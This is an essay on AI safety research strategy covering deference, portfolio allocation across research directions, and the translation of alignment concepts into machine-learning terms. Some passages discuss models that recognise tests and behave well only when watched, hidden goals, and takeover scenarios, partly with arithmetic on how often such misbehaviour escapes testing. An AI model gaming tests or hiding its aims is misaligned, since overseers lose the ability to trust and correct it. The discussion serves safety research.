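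Shared errors reduce the gain too. Suppose that in a fifth of cases all five researchers are wrong because they rely on the same false premise. In the other cases each is independently right 87.5% of the time, so each researcher's overall accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.875 = 70%. The majority is then right 79% of the time instead of 84%, and adding more researchers who share the premise can't raise this above 80%.

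AI safety may have had such a premise. Ben Garfinkel argued that the classic arguments about sudden progress did not properly distinguish a jump to human-level AI from a jump beyond it to superintelligence, and so made the second look more likely than it was. Everyone who learned the subject from the same few texts could have reasoned carefully and still made this mistake.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

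Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who helped make the 2019 map of disputed hypotheses, thinks the argument about accuracy mostly misses the point. Commenting on a later post by Nanda, he argued that a researcher's job is to find out what nobody yet knows, and that she can't do this by adopting someone else's conclusions.

In Shah's example, Bob asks Alice, an expert, what is most valuable to work on, and she says "robustness", meaning that neural networks should behave reliably in unfamiliar conditions. That one word leaves out her detailed model of what could go wrong. If Bob starts a robustness project without that model, he will probably improve robustness in some way that does nothing for safety. Shah gives him perhaps a 1% chance of valuable progress. Suppose Bob's own thinking leads him instead to methods that discourage a system from having large side effects, and that he has a 50%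 chance of valuable progress there. Alice is more likely to be right about the best direction, but Bob should still work on his own idea unless progress on robustness is worth more than 50 times as much.

The argument depends heavily on that 1%. If Alice spent an afternoon explaining her reasons to Bob and raised his chance to 10%, robustness would need to be worth only five times as much. Shah acknowledges that Bob would probably do more good on Alice's agenda if she were there to supervise him. Nanda agreed that he had understated this point, and he credits much of his own progress to regular advice from Chris Olah, his mentor at Anthropic, whose way of thinking he was trying to absorb.

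In a similar example from Nanda about choosing between experts, ten good researchers all believe different things. He has no reason to favour any of them, so overall he gives each a 10% chance of being right. If he divided a year equally among their agendas, he would spend about five weeks on each and probably master none. If he instead picked one researcher at random and fully adopted that person's views, he would have a 10% chance of spending a productive year on the right agenda. He expects to achieve much more this way, although he would have learned nothing about who is right.

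### Mistakes that lead somewhere

Researchers who commit to a definite view will often be wrong. Adam Shimi considers this normal. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, he says that he wouldn't bet on any existing alignment proposal, yet he wants more work on many of them. Copernicus's astronomy at first matched the observations less well than Ptolemy's. The mathematician Goro Shimura said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes in the right direction. The two of them formulated a conjecture that Andrew Wiles eventually used to prove Fermat's last theorem.

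Shimi's examples from alignment are more modest. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, posed the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. Shimi disagreed with how the centre stated it and with each proposed solution, but he saw that the problem pushed people either to solve it or to explain exactly why they could not.

Wentworth (2023), in *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP*, uses the example of two people in a dark room to describe how a wrong idea can help. One remembers each spot where she bumped into something, and keeps hitting the same wall in new places. The other guesses that there is a wall, and even if he misplaces it slightly, each bump helps him correct his picture of the room.

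In the comments he adds an example from machine learning. Training a neural network is like walking downhill through a landscape where height represents error. When training goes badly, one researcher suspects that the network is stuck in a small hollow. She can restart it elsewhere and see whether it does better, but her idea suggests few other tests. Another suspects a long, narrow valley, where each step overshoots from one side to the other and makes little progress along the bottom. He can measure the valley's shape, check whether the steps go back and forth, and try a method designed for such terrain. If he is wrong, he will see it in several results at once and have to revise other beliefs about the network too. A cautious colleague who says only that many things could be wrong has no particular reason to run any of these tests.

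Readers of Shimi's essay raised some good objections. Many great ideas looked like garbage at first, but so did many bad ones, and historians mostly remember those that succeeded. Science can also use an idea that fails at its original purpose but solves something else, whereas alignment researchers have one particular problem to solve, and Shimi himself thought they might have only 5 to 15 years. Another reader feared that people who aim for variety will abandon careful reasoning too early and produce wild ideas. A reader also suggested that somebody should try to prove alignment impossible, as Gödel proved that mathematics could not be both complete and consistent, because otherwise the whole community is betting that a solution exists. Shimi was open to this.

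The history therefore gives little idea of how often an unpromising direction succeeds, but it does suggest that researchers should prefer ideas definite enough to fail visibly. Failures are easier to see under the repair model than under the takeover model, where a mistaken idea may appear to work until it is too late.

### Deep models in a growing field

If good research depends on detailed models, a field can't grow just by hiring clever people. Ben Pace, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, makes this argument in a dialogue between two characters. One wants to bring in talented outsiders quickly. The other compares a safety team with a new company, whose founders reach unusual conclusions by a long chain of reasoning and then base thousands of decisions on them. A co-founder who shares less than 90% of the founders' deep models will keep making decisions that don't fit. Even the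 web designer needs to understand what the organisation is for. The field should therefore grow slowly enough for newcomers to learn what its members already know.

This could easily produce a community in which everyone thinks alike. In the discussion that followed, Pace explained that he wanted teams to share only the fundamentals. For example, if a new company has to get 20 steps of reasoning right, ten about running any company and ten about its own product, investors should insist on the first ten and welcome variety in the rest. His cautious character says that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute especially want colleagues who understand their models thoroughly and still disagree.

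It is hard to know which ten steps belong to the fundamentals. If each is 95% likely to be right, all ten are right with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%. In the other 40% of cases, every team starts from at least one false step, however varied their later work is. Outsiders can't easily check the steps either, because experts may be unable to put years of thinking into words. Pace suggested testing such experts for consistency and seeing whether they make good new predictions.

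People who come to AI safety by another route offer a different check on the classic arguments. One researcher, with a background in numerical algorithms, began working on AI safety before reading the standard book and said that these arguments needed some repair but were not particularly hard to fix. This is mildly reassuring, although the researcher was learning from others in the field at the time.

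### Working on an idea without believing it

Independence seems to require people to hold beliefs they have good reason to doubt. Lewis's argument implies that a researcher who knows that nine able colleagues disagree with her should move most of the way towards their views. Some philosophers avoid this conflict by separating what to believe from what to work on.

Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a scientific tradition (treating it as true) and pursuing it (working in it). *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) reports that Laudan thought it rational to pursue a tradition if it was progressing faster than its rivals, measured by how well its theories solved problems over time. Suppose an older tradition has solved 40 problems in 50 years but only one in the last five years, while a newer tradition has solved six problems, all in the last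 three years. A scientist could accept the older tradition but pursue the newer one. Von Eckardt criticised this rule using the example of cognitive science. The rule would also cause problems in AI safety, because a new direction may be progressing quickly only because it started with the easy problems. If every scientist followed the rule, they would also all pursue the same tradition.

Will Fleisher's account allows more variety. In *Rational Endorsement* he describes Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and she agrees that this is more likely. But few people are working on the rival theory, that moths use the colours to signal to one another, so she pursues it. She gathers evidence for it, defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true, though outside work she admits she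 doesn't believe it.

Fleisher calls her attitude endorsement. A researcher who endorses a theory uses it as a premise in her work, plans her research around it, feels obliged to defend it and does not drop it at the first bad result. She can endorse a theory she thinks is improbable, but not one she knows is false. In Fleisher's example, one theory has an 80% chance of being true and another has a 20% chance. If everyone works on the likelier one, nobody will be ready if it fails, so the community needs some people to work on the other. This need gives a researcher a good reason to work on the less likely theory, but it is not evidence that the theory is true.

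Reasons for endorsing a theory have to concern the success of the inquiry. This rules out a good sandwich shop near the laboratory, even if eating well helps researchers think. Nanda's point about motivation is relevant, though, because people contribute more to work they like. Fleisher also cites a dispute over small skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores, which some scientists assign to a new human species and others to modern humans with a disease. According to two philosophers who studied the case, the disagreement made each side look for new evidence, re-examine old assumptions and answer objections it might otherwise have ignored.

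This distinction lets a researcher be modest about a view and still commit to working on it. Suppose her independent impression is a 60% chance that interpretability is the best way to detect hidden goals, but her overall belief is 20%. She can tell a funder 20%, mention the 60% separately, and spend the next three years on interpretability. Nanda does roughly this, since he tries to form his own views but defers a good deal on big decisions. Ellie goes further and works on one theory although even her independent impression favours the other. Fleisher's *How to Endorse Conciliationism* applies the idea to the view that we should give weight to disagreement. That view has many able opponents, so by its own standard its supporters should doubt it, but they can still endorse it and argue for it.

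The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson calls this spineless, since someone who asserts a theory in a lecture and afterwards, over drinks, gives it a 40% chance seems to have abandoned it. Fleisher, in *A Defense of Endorsement*, replies that it takes courage to keep defending a view when you can see how strong the case against it is. He answers the charge of insincerity by distinguishing two kinds of assertion. Researchers expect listeners to believe them when they report an experiment, but to argue back when they advocate a controversial theory. Outside research, for example when betting or advising on public policy, they should go by their beliefs.

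The boundary between research and policy is less clear in AI safety because officials and journalists read the same essays as researchers. They may mistake a bold claim about catastrophe for what its author believes, when it was meant to start a debate. Researchers who advocate a theory they think is unlikely should therefore say in the same essay how likely they think it is overall. They also need a rule for when to give up on a theory. Fleisher deliberately gives extra weight to a theory once a researcher has endorsed it, so that she will persist through setbacks, but in a field that may have only a few years, this could keep her working on a failed agenda for too long.

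### How much independent thinking there is

The argument for independent models would matter little in practice if few people had one, and Wentworth thinks most people in most fields don't. He thinks many people who feel like impostors are right, because their profession expects an understanding they lack and they keep up appearances (hence "LARP", or live-action role-playing, in his title). His grandfather, for example, did well for years as an estate agent without asking why clients chose him. They mostly knew him from town events and local politics, so when he withdrew from those in old age, business slowed and he didn't know why.

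Wentworth was writing about machine learning and about professions in general, and his evidence is years of conversation. Thomas Kwa, another researcher, replied that many papers at a leading machine learning conference showed deep models. He also suggested that the researchers were sensible to trust their experiments more than their models, and noted that a less principled training method sometimes beats a more principled one. Wentworth guessed that 10–20% of that work showed real understanding, so the typical researcher would still lack it. He accepts that such people can make plenty of progress if they quickly find out what works. Alignment researchers often can't count on such quick feedback, so they need good models more and have a harder time detecting bad ones.

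A 2026 essay makes a similar complaint about AI safety itself. Its author had spoken individually with about 75 fellows on training programmes, mostly in AI governance. The author thought a large fraction could not explain step by step how AI would cause a catastrophe, predict what a leading researcher would say about a new question, or write down their own account and mark where they relied on others. The programmes last 8 to 12 weeks, mentors usually supply the project, and future employers want to see a finished paper. Few fellows want to tell their mentor that they don't know why superintelligence is dangerous. These are one person's impressions, and the author admits to fitting the description too.

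The author's remedy is to write an argument for the danger from scratch, without consulting anything, and to investigate the places where it breaks down. This is a good way to discover what you have taken on trust, but it is a weaker test of independence, because five fellows who have read the same essays could all reconstruct the same argument with the same false premise.

Forming an inside view also takes a long time. Nanda was still very confused after more than a year of full-time safety research, and he points out that a doctorate takes several years to give someone an inside view of a much narrower question. He guessed that perhaps 40% of the people who try have similar trouble. He recommends spending about 10% of one's time on such questions in the long run, and more when choosing a career. He also advises people to do research and talk to others instead of thinking in isolation, although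 Shah reports that he formed his own views by spending months alone in his room.

Most people's efforts to form their own views may bring little benefit. One reader of Nanda's post thought he had undervalued the benefit to the community, because the arguments for AI risk had improved greatly in about two years as more people published their own views. The tentative reply was that this benefit looks much smaller when divided among everyone who tried, since it probably came from a few people, and that those most willing to give up are the least likely to be among them. Nobody has measured the effect, but the reply fits the earlier arithmetic, in which weak independent judges added little.

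For the reasons Shah gives, people who lead research need a detailed model, even if it often turns out to be wrong. He asks only that people in policy or operations understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to a new question. A newcomer who finds building a model miserable can probably stop without much loss, provided she says whose view she is following so that others don't count it twice.

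## Spreading research effort or concentrating it

Even with good models of AI risk, a research community has to decide how many people should work on the directions each model supports. It can spread people across many directions or put nearly everyone on the one that looks best. Spreading people out is popular in AI safety, but some of the reasons people give for it are much better than others.

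### The portfolio argument

Victoria Krakovna points out in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017) that research teams have to make assumptions because nobody knows what advanced AI will look like. A team that expects future systems to resemble today's can experiment on current ones, while a team that doesn't has more reason to work from first principles. Teams also differ over whether to define a concept such as harm explicitly or let a system learn it from human feedback, and over whether advanced AI will be one unified agent or many separately trained parts that can check each other.

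Krakovna considers a line of research worthwhile if it helps to cover the space of reasonable assumptions. She defended the controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) because no other group was working from the same combination of assumptions. She also wanted more people to study systems made of separate parts, and less popular ways of training agents. Her rule is good for finding gaps, but a community can't use it to decide how many people should work on each. A field could cover every reasonable assumption but have too few people working on any of them to finish the work.

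In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that what is best for one researcher may be bad for the community. A single researcher should usually specialise in the approach with the highest expected value, meaning its benefit weighted by its chance of success. But if everybody does this and their judgements are similar, they will crowd into a few areas, and the community will fail if those areas do. Hendrycks and Woodside think this nearly happened with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Safety researchers put a very large share of their effort into it, and few worked on other kinds of deep learning, which turned out to be at least as promising. Developers have since gone back to reinforcement learning to train language models to reason and act, so abandoning it would also have been a mistake.

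They add that neglected problems can become harder to fix over time, and that a community with several lines of research can start work before it has settled its biggest disputes. But they don't recommend funding an idea that has no connection to catastrophe just because it is different.

*Playing in the dark*, a 2026 essay, goes further and doubts that anyone can tell which research is going well. A strong poker professional's edge over a competent player is about 5% of the money wagered, so luck hides the difference in skill until they have played roughly 100,000 hands, and humanity gets only one hand with powerful AI. The essay compares researchers who rush towards each surprising new result to small children playing soccer, who all chase the ball. It recommends behaving like an early-stage investor, who backs many odd-looking companies, expects most to fail, and commits for a decade without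 moving money in response to unreliable early results.

### Why the investor's reason doesn't carry over

Neel Nanda replied to Hendrycks and Woodside that the analogy with finance was mistaken. Investors diversify to reduce variance, the spread of possible outcomes, and will accept a lower expected return in exchange. AI safety researchers want to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, so Nanda thinks only the expected reduction in risk should count.

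Suppose a community has 100 researchers and two models of AI risk. Model A has a 60% chance of being true, in which case only direction A helps. Model B has a 40% chance of being true, in which case only direction B helps. Each researcher on the right direction adds one percentage point to the chance of preventing a catastrophe. If everyone works on A, the community has a 60% chance overall of preventing it. If the researchers split evenly, the chance falls to 50%, whichever model is true. An investor might accept a lower expected return to be sure of keeping half her money, but an even split of researchers secures no partial result, because humanity either survives or doesn't.

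*Uncorrelated Bets*, a post about charitable giving, explains why investors are right to care about variance. In its example, one share has a 95% chance each year of growing tenfold and a 5% chance of becoming worthless. Another has an even chance of doubling or staying the same. After a year, the riskier share is worth 9.5 times the stake on average and the safer one 1.5 times. But someone who puts all her money in the riskier share every year has about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of having any left after a century, because one bad year leaves her nothing to reinvest.

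The post recommends that charities also diversify. One reader replied that most charitable projects don't return money that can be spent again, so donors should choose the project with the highest expected value. This argument seems right for research whose benefit is preventing a single catastrophe. It is less convincing when a community's reputation and trained people are at stake, because the community needs them for its later work, and losing them all on one failed direction would resemble the investor's bad year.

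Ignorance alone doesn't justify spreading researchers out either. If models A and B were equally likely in the example, every division of the researchers would give a 50% chance of success, so the community would have no reason to prefer spreading out over concentrating, or the reverse.

### When an extra researcher adds less

Spreading effort is compatible with Nanda's objection if returns diminish, so that each extra researcher in a direction adds less than the one before. Early researchers take the most promising problems, and later ones have to look harder for useful work. The philosopher Philip Kitcher used similar reasoning to explain why science can benefit when some scientists work on the less likely theory.

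To see the effect, keep the same 100 researchers and two models, but now suppose that x researchers on the right direction succeed with probability 1 − e^(−x/50). Ten researchers would have an 18% chance, 50 would have 63%, and 100 would have 86%. If x of them work on A, the community's total chance of success is

0.6(1 − e^(−x/50)) + 0.4(1 − e^(−(100−x)/50))

When everybody works on A, the last researcher to join adds only 0.16 percentage points. She would add 0.79 points by becoming the first to work on B, about five times as much, although B is less likely to be true. The community should keep moving people until one more researcher adds the same in either direction. This happens when

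0.6e^(−x/50) = 0.4e^(−(100−x)/50), so x = 50 + 25 ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 60

The best division therefore depends on how returns behave. This table gives the chance of success under the two assumptions so far, and under a third in which a direction needs at least 70 researchers and then certainly succeeds if its model is true:

| Researchers on A and B | Each adds the same | Each adds less | At least 70 needed |
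|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 60 and 40 | 52% | 64% | 0% |
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 63% | 0% |
| 0 and 100 | 40% | 35% | 40% |

With diminishing returns, an even split does almost as well as the best one, so the researchers can disagree substantially about the probabilities without losing much. They should all work on A only if its probability is above about 88%. The best split also depends on the size of the field. With these numbers, the first 20 researchers should all choose A, and the community should then divide newcomers equally. Nanda similarly said that AI safety was so small compared with machine learning that it might not have reached diminishing returns.

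Nanda also gave two reasons why returns might increase instead. Research is hard in a field with nobody else in it, so the second and third researchers may add more than the first. Alignment research might also reduce risk only once it is fully mature, in which case he thought we should put all our effort into the direction most likely to matter. The last column of the table shows this situation. However, if each direction needed only 50 researchers, an even split would guarantee success, and a community of 140 could staff both directions even if each needed 70. A community should therefore ask how many directions it can support at a useful size before it decides how widely to spread.

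Nobody knows the shape of these curves, and people with different models of AI risk will guess differently. Under the repair model, half-finished work can still prevent some harm, so diminishing returns are plausible. Under the takeover model, a half-finished method for controlling an AI's goals may be worth nothing, which gives people who hold that model an extra reason to concentrate their effort.

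### What it is worth to find out

Another justification that survives Nanda's objection is the value of information, the improvement a community can expect from learning something before it acts. If the 100 researchers could learn for certain which model is true, they would all work on the right direction and have an 86% chance of success instead of 64%. Just 51 researchers on the right direction would match the original 64%, so it would be worth using up to about 49 of the 100 to settle the question, provided they settled it quickly enough for the others to use the answer.

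This is a strong reason to try to resolve disagreements, but only when the evidence is good. A test that gives the right answer 80% of the time would still be valuable. If it favoured A, the probability of A would rise to 86%, and about 95 researchers should work on A. If it favoured B, about 75 should work on B. On average, the community's chance of success would rise to 71%, which makes the test worth about 22 researchers. But a debate that was equally likely to move the probability of A from 60% to 65% or to 55% would be worth only about half a researcher. Even the best crux in the 2023 study of sceptics and worried researchers closed only a small part of the gap between them. By this reckoning, few people should spend their careers on questions like that, although experiments that test a model may be worth a lot.

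Finding out which model is true is even more useful when a direction needs 70 researchers. The community can put 70 people on A, and the other 30 would add nothing there. If those 30 can find out in time which model is true, the chance of success rises from 60% to 100%. Even a community that concentrates its main effort should therefore consider paying some people to question its choice.

Working on a direction can also produce information about it. Nanda saw this as a reason for a diverse portfolio, since a small team may convince other people that its subfield is valuable. A reader of *Uncorrelated Bets* added that a project with no funding may close, even if later evidence would have made it the best choice. A donor who expects to learn more should sometimes fund such a project even though it looks worse today. Refusing to fund it may also discourage people from starting similar ones.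 Hendrycks and Woodside's story about reinforcement learning supports this argument better than the comparison with shares, because a few more specialists in other kinds of deep learning would have let the field change course sooner.

These arguments conflict with the advice in *Playing in the dark* to ignore early results. If those results carry almost no information, small exploratory teams can't teach the community much, and there is little reason to keep an option open. *Playing in the dark* does recommend investing in new ways to find out whether AI is going well, but that makes sense only if someone can eventually do better than guessing.

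### Who is good at what

Nanda's other consideration was comparative advantage, which depends on how good each person is at one kind of work relative to another. Over two years, one researcher might complete eight interpretability projects or six governance projects, while a colleague could complete four or one. The first researcher is better at both. But if each field needs one of them and the projects are equally valuable, she should work on governance and her colleague on interpretability, because together they will finish ten projects instead of nine.

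Comparative advantage matters most when a community is near its best division. At 60 and 40, another ordinary researcher would add about 0.36 percentage points whichever direction she joined, so even a modest difference in skill should decide where she works. Nanda said that he was much more productive at interpretability than at anything else he had tried. An advantage like his could easily outweigh a small difference in how promising two directions look. But comparative advantage spreads people out only if their skills differ, and a community that recruits mostly machine learning students will have many people best suited to the same work.

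Researchers also need to consider what others will do anyway. In a 2026 discussion of alignment research, one participant cited an argument from the writer Wei Dai that AI companies already have reasons to solve problems that are easy for executives and politicians to see. Suppose the companies employ 100 people on direction A, and 100 independent researchers are choosing between A and B. With the curve above, the best split of all 200 is about 110 on A and 90 on B, so about 90 of the independent researchers should work on B, even though they all think A is more likely to be right.

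### Whether most research avoids the hard part

The discussion so far has treated each direction as having a fair chance of helping under some plausible model, but some researchers deny this about most of the work in the field. In July 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI examined about a dozen research plans and asked whether each would solve what he considers the central problem if it succeeded. He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point start to work far outside the situations it was trained in, while its good behaviour does not carry over, which he calls the "sharp left turn". Similarly, evolution shaped people to have children, but they invented birth control once they became clever enough.

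One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares thought this did not remove the difficulty, since the developers would still have to keep the system truthful after the turn. Another plan was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. He expected the second system to lose track of the first as soon as the first began to think in new concepts. He saw dividing AI into narrow services as an attempt to avoid the problem. He approved of interpretability research but thought most of it was not ambitious enough. Wentworth's research on natural abstractions was one of the few plans he thought addressed the central problem, although he doubted its key hypothesis. Soares warned that he might be misrepresenting these plans, and he had not checked most of his summaries with the people concerned.

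Soares doesn't object to variety. He wrote that if 200 people were pursuing a hundred largely uncorrelated plans like Wentworth's, he would start to think the odds were good. Suppose each plan has a 2% chance of success. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%, compared with 11% for six plans. The chance would be lower if the plans tended to fail in the same circumstances. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares had explained that he was pessimistic mainly because almost nobody was working on the central technical challenges, not because he thought them extraordinarily hard.

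If Soares is right, a portfolio can look much more diverse than it is. Suppose 90 of the 100 researchers work on nine directions that will all fail if the sharp left turn is real, and the other ten work on directions that help only if it is. If effort within each group adds up as it did in the earlier example, the community is making only two bets. Someone who thinks the turn has a 50% chance of being real should want 50 researchers on each, which would raise the chance of success from 51% to 63%. The 90–10 division is best for someone who puts that chance at about 17%, so anyone who thinks the turn is likelier than that should want more people working on Soares's problem, even if they are less confident than he is.

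### Why easy problems attract people

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, tries to explain why most of a field could end up working on the wrong problems. He compares alignment researchers to the drunk man in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. In his example, one newcomer spends a few months on getting an AI to report what it knows. She learns why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Another newcomer works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He gets modest but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him. Over time the field fills up with people like him, whether or not their work reduces the risk.

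He adds that when people meet a hard problem and don't see how to start, they flinch, switch to an easier one, and justify the switch afterwards. He also suspects that a company determined to build advanced AI will adopt whichever expert's theory is most compatible with doing so.

The selection effect is plausible, and it makes a direction's popularity poor evidence of its value. But as Wentworth acknowledges, the same process would operate if the easy problems were the right ones. He assumes they are not, and refers readers to Soares's essay and his own earlier work for the argument. The claim about flinching is harder to test, because he expects people who flinch to justify their choice, and people with good reasons for their choice would do so too.

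One reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensible attention to what people can solve. The earlier arithmetic partly supports this view. Suppose both models are equally likely but progress on the hard problem is ten times slower, so that x researchers solve it with probability 1 − e^(−x/500). Then none of the 100 researchers should work on it, because the first would add about 0.10 percentage points, while even the hundredth researcher on the easier problem adds 0.14. Putting someone on the hard problem becomes worthwhile only when the field grows beyond about 115 people.

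Wentworth thinks that some people would progress much faster than others. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard problems tend to see ways to approach them. He therefore wants to recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. Funding a small group and seeing whether it makes progress would be a cheap test of this argument from comparative advantage. But it would be hard to agree on what counts as progress, since Wentworth's complaint is that funders reward results that are easy to see.

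### When researchers arrive at the same question

Another reason to concentrate effort may be that researchers have independently converged on the same problem. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Wentworth said that people tend to reach similar views the longer they stay in the field. He said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had come from very different directions and were all working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. One reader, who was considering how diverse alignment research should be, concluded from the interview that researchers who had all found one question the most promising should not leave it just to diversify.

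When researchers have many questions to choose from and independently choose the same one, their agreement is strong evidence that it is the right one. Suppose there are ten candidate questions, one of which is right. Each researcher has a 40% chance of choosing the right one and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong ones at random. If three researchers independently choose the same question, there is a 96% chance that it is right. Their agreement would be little evidence if they had copied each other, just as in a vote.

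Wentworth did not claim to have developed his views completely independently, since he had read Yudkowsky's essays at college, followed MIRI's work for years and attended its summer programme in 2019. He pointed out that many people with similar exposure, including many MIRI employees, had not reached the same conclusions. That makes it less likely that he merely absorbed his views, but it also means convergence is less general than his three examples suggest. People who disagree with a field's main questions may also leave it, which would make everyone who stays for a long time seem to converge.

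*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, reaches the opposite conclusion about similar work. It is sceptical of Christiano's later mathematical research because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and crude tricks. Even if the three researchers had found the right question, diminishing returns would limit how many others should join them. If their agreement raised the probability of a direction from 60% to 80%, about 85 of 100 researchers should work on it under the earlier formula.

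### The reply from people who work on current systems

By late 2025, Nanda was leading a team at Google DeepMind that had moved away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it would instead choose problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, take account of its comparative advantage, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are problems that researchers can test on today's models and that resemble ones they expect to face later.

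*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's research on whether its Claude Sonnet model could tell when it was being tested. Steering, a simple technique that changes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, worked better there than more complex methods. Nanda's team advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and to invent new ones only when those fail. The team still allows curiosity-driven projects, but with a time limit and a proxy task to check the results.

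*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes the hope that such work will quickly produce tools for problems like detecting hidden goals. Rob Wiblin, introducing his July 2025 interview with Nanda, said that even incomplete tools should help, such as ones that pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. Those tools would miss about 19% of the concepts (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), so researchers would need other techniques to fill the gaps.

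Nanda's team claims only that more researchers should take this approach on the margin, which leaves room for those who still want complete understanding. But Richard Ngo, formerly at OpenAI, objected in a comment on the team's essay to judging research by its foreseeable benefits at all. He suggested that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. If he is right, a community that expects every project to have a plan that will work within ten years will neglect some of its best opportunities.

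Rohin Shah answered that most progress comes from what Ngo was calling engineering, which includes much ordinary academic science. He thought that monitoring a model's written reasoning, restricting what untrusted systems can do and improving human oversight could each prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand that they would work. He also suggested that success follows an S-shaped curve, on which many modest improvements help if the outcome could go either way. An improvement that multiplies the odds of success by 1.1 would raise a 50% chance to about 52.4%, but a 1% chance to only about 1.1%. Someone nearly certain of failure will therefore see little point in modest improvements and will look for a breakthrough.

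This explains much of the disagreement, but Ngo said he put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. He objected that engineering work could easily do harm as well as good, so the field would be relying on luck. Shah agreed that any part of the field had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but thought the total effect was clearly positive.

They also disagree about what success on current systems shows. In a 2026 exchange with Ngo, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team sketched a plan for developers to build successive generations of AI that works only if no generation takes over. Ngo replied that developers have no reliable signal of how close a system is to taking over, so the plan could appear to be working until it failed. In 2022, Soares had similarly criticized people who planned to wait for more evidence, because he did not expect much more to arrive in time.

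*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, objects to pursuing understanding and immediate usefulness in the same project. Interpretability takes extra work, yet researchers compare its results with those of simpler methods that treat the model as a black box. Work that beats those methods continues, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The author thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measurement. A community can still pursue both by assigning them to different teams and judging each team by its own aim. This fits Hendrycks and Woodside's advice that individuals should specialise even when the community diversifies.

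## Whether incompatible conceptual frameworks should be kept apart or translated

Giving rival aims to separate teams works only if each team can use what the other finds. This is difficult when the teams use different conceptual frameworks, because a result stated in one framework may be hard to express in the other. Alignment researchers have had this difficulty with mainstream machine learning (ML) for years, and many tried to overcome it by restating their ideas in ML terms. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) calls that effort, including his own part in it, a significant mistake.

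### What Ngo thinks translation lost

In the ML framework of the 2010s, an AI system was a function fitted to data, or an agent maximising a reward its designers had specified. Alignment researchers talked instead about what a system wants and what it knows about itself. Ngo recalls that even the idea of instructing an AI in ordinary language puzzled many ML researchers, because they expected a system's goal to come from its reward function.

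Situational awareness fitted the old framework even less well. A system has it if it knows facts about its own situation, such as that it is an AI model and that somebody is testing it. ML researchers use a system's behaviour on test examples to estimate how it will behave on similar examples in use, which assumes that it doesn't treat tests differently. Suppose a model would misbehave on 5% of real requests, but it recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly on those. The testers will see it misbehave in only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of tests. In the old framework, they could say that their examples differed from real requests, but not that the model knew it was being tested. Ngo believes this concept helped draw Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, into alignment research after Ajeya Cotra gave a talk about it at OpenAI.

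Language models have since made both ideas ordinary. Ngo sees this as a victory for the alignment framework, but he thinks ML researchers added the new terms without rethinking the old ones. He expects that most of them would give a confused answer if asked why a model follows instructions. Before there was evidence, persuading them was slow. They raised objections that seemed like nitpicking to alignment researchers, partly because the concepts didn't match and partly, he suspects, because accepting the ideas would have upset their career plans.

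He also thinks translation damaged some of the ideas. One example is the term "goal misgeneralization". Researchers used it for an agent they had trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. The term implies that the agent learned the wrong lesson, but Ngo objects that "correct generalization" isn't well defined. "Get the coin" and "go right" fitted the training equally well, so nothing in the data makes either an error. The term also suggests that better training would fix the problem, whereas the original worry was that training may never settle which goal a system acquires.

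Sutskever's later work on weak-to-strong generalization also stayed within the ML framework, and Ngo thought it unpromising from the start. OpenAI's researchers trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers, to imitate people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. They measured how much of the performance gap between the two models the strong model recovered. For example, if the weak model scores 60%, and the strong one scores 90% when trained on correct answers and 80% when trained on the weak model's answers, it recovers (80 − 60) / (90 − 60) ≈ 67% of the gap. Ngo gives little detail about his objection, but alignment researchers care about the difference between a model that has worked out what its supervisor wanted and one that has aims of its own and answers well because someone is watching, and both can get the same score.

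Ngo's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, written with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, set out to explain alignment concepts to ML researchers. A conference chair rejected it as too speculative despite favourable reviews, but a leading conference accepted a later version. Ngo now values the paper much less because its main aim was the kind of translation he has come to doubt.

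Ngo is less sure about Owain Evans's research on "out-of-context reasoning", in which a model uses facts from its training that are not in the prompt. Evans and colleagues trained a model on the statement that a fictional chatbot answers in German, then tested whether the model would answer in German when playing that chatbot. This ability is part of situational awareness, and describing it in ML terms made it measurable. The case seems to support translation more than Ngo allows, because the ability Evans measured still bears on the original worry.

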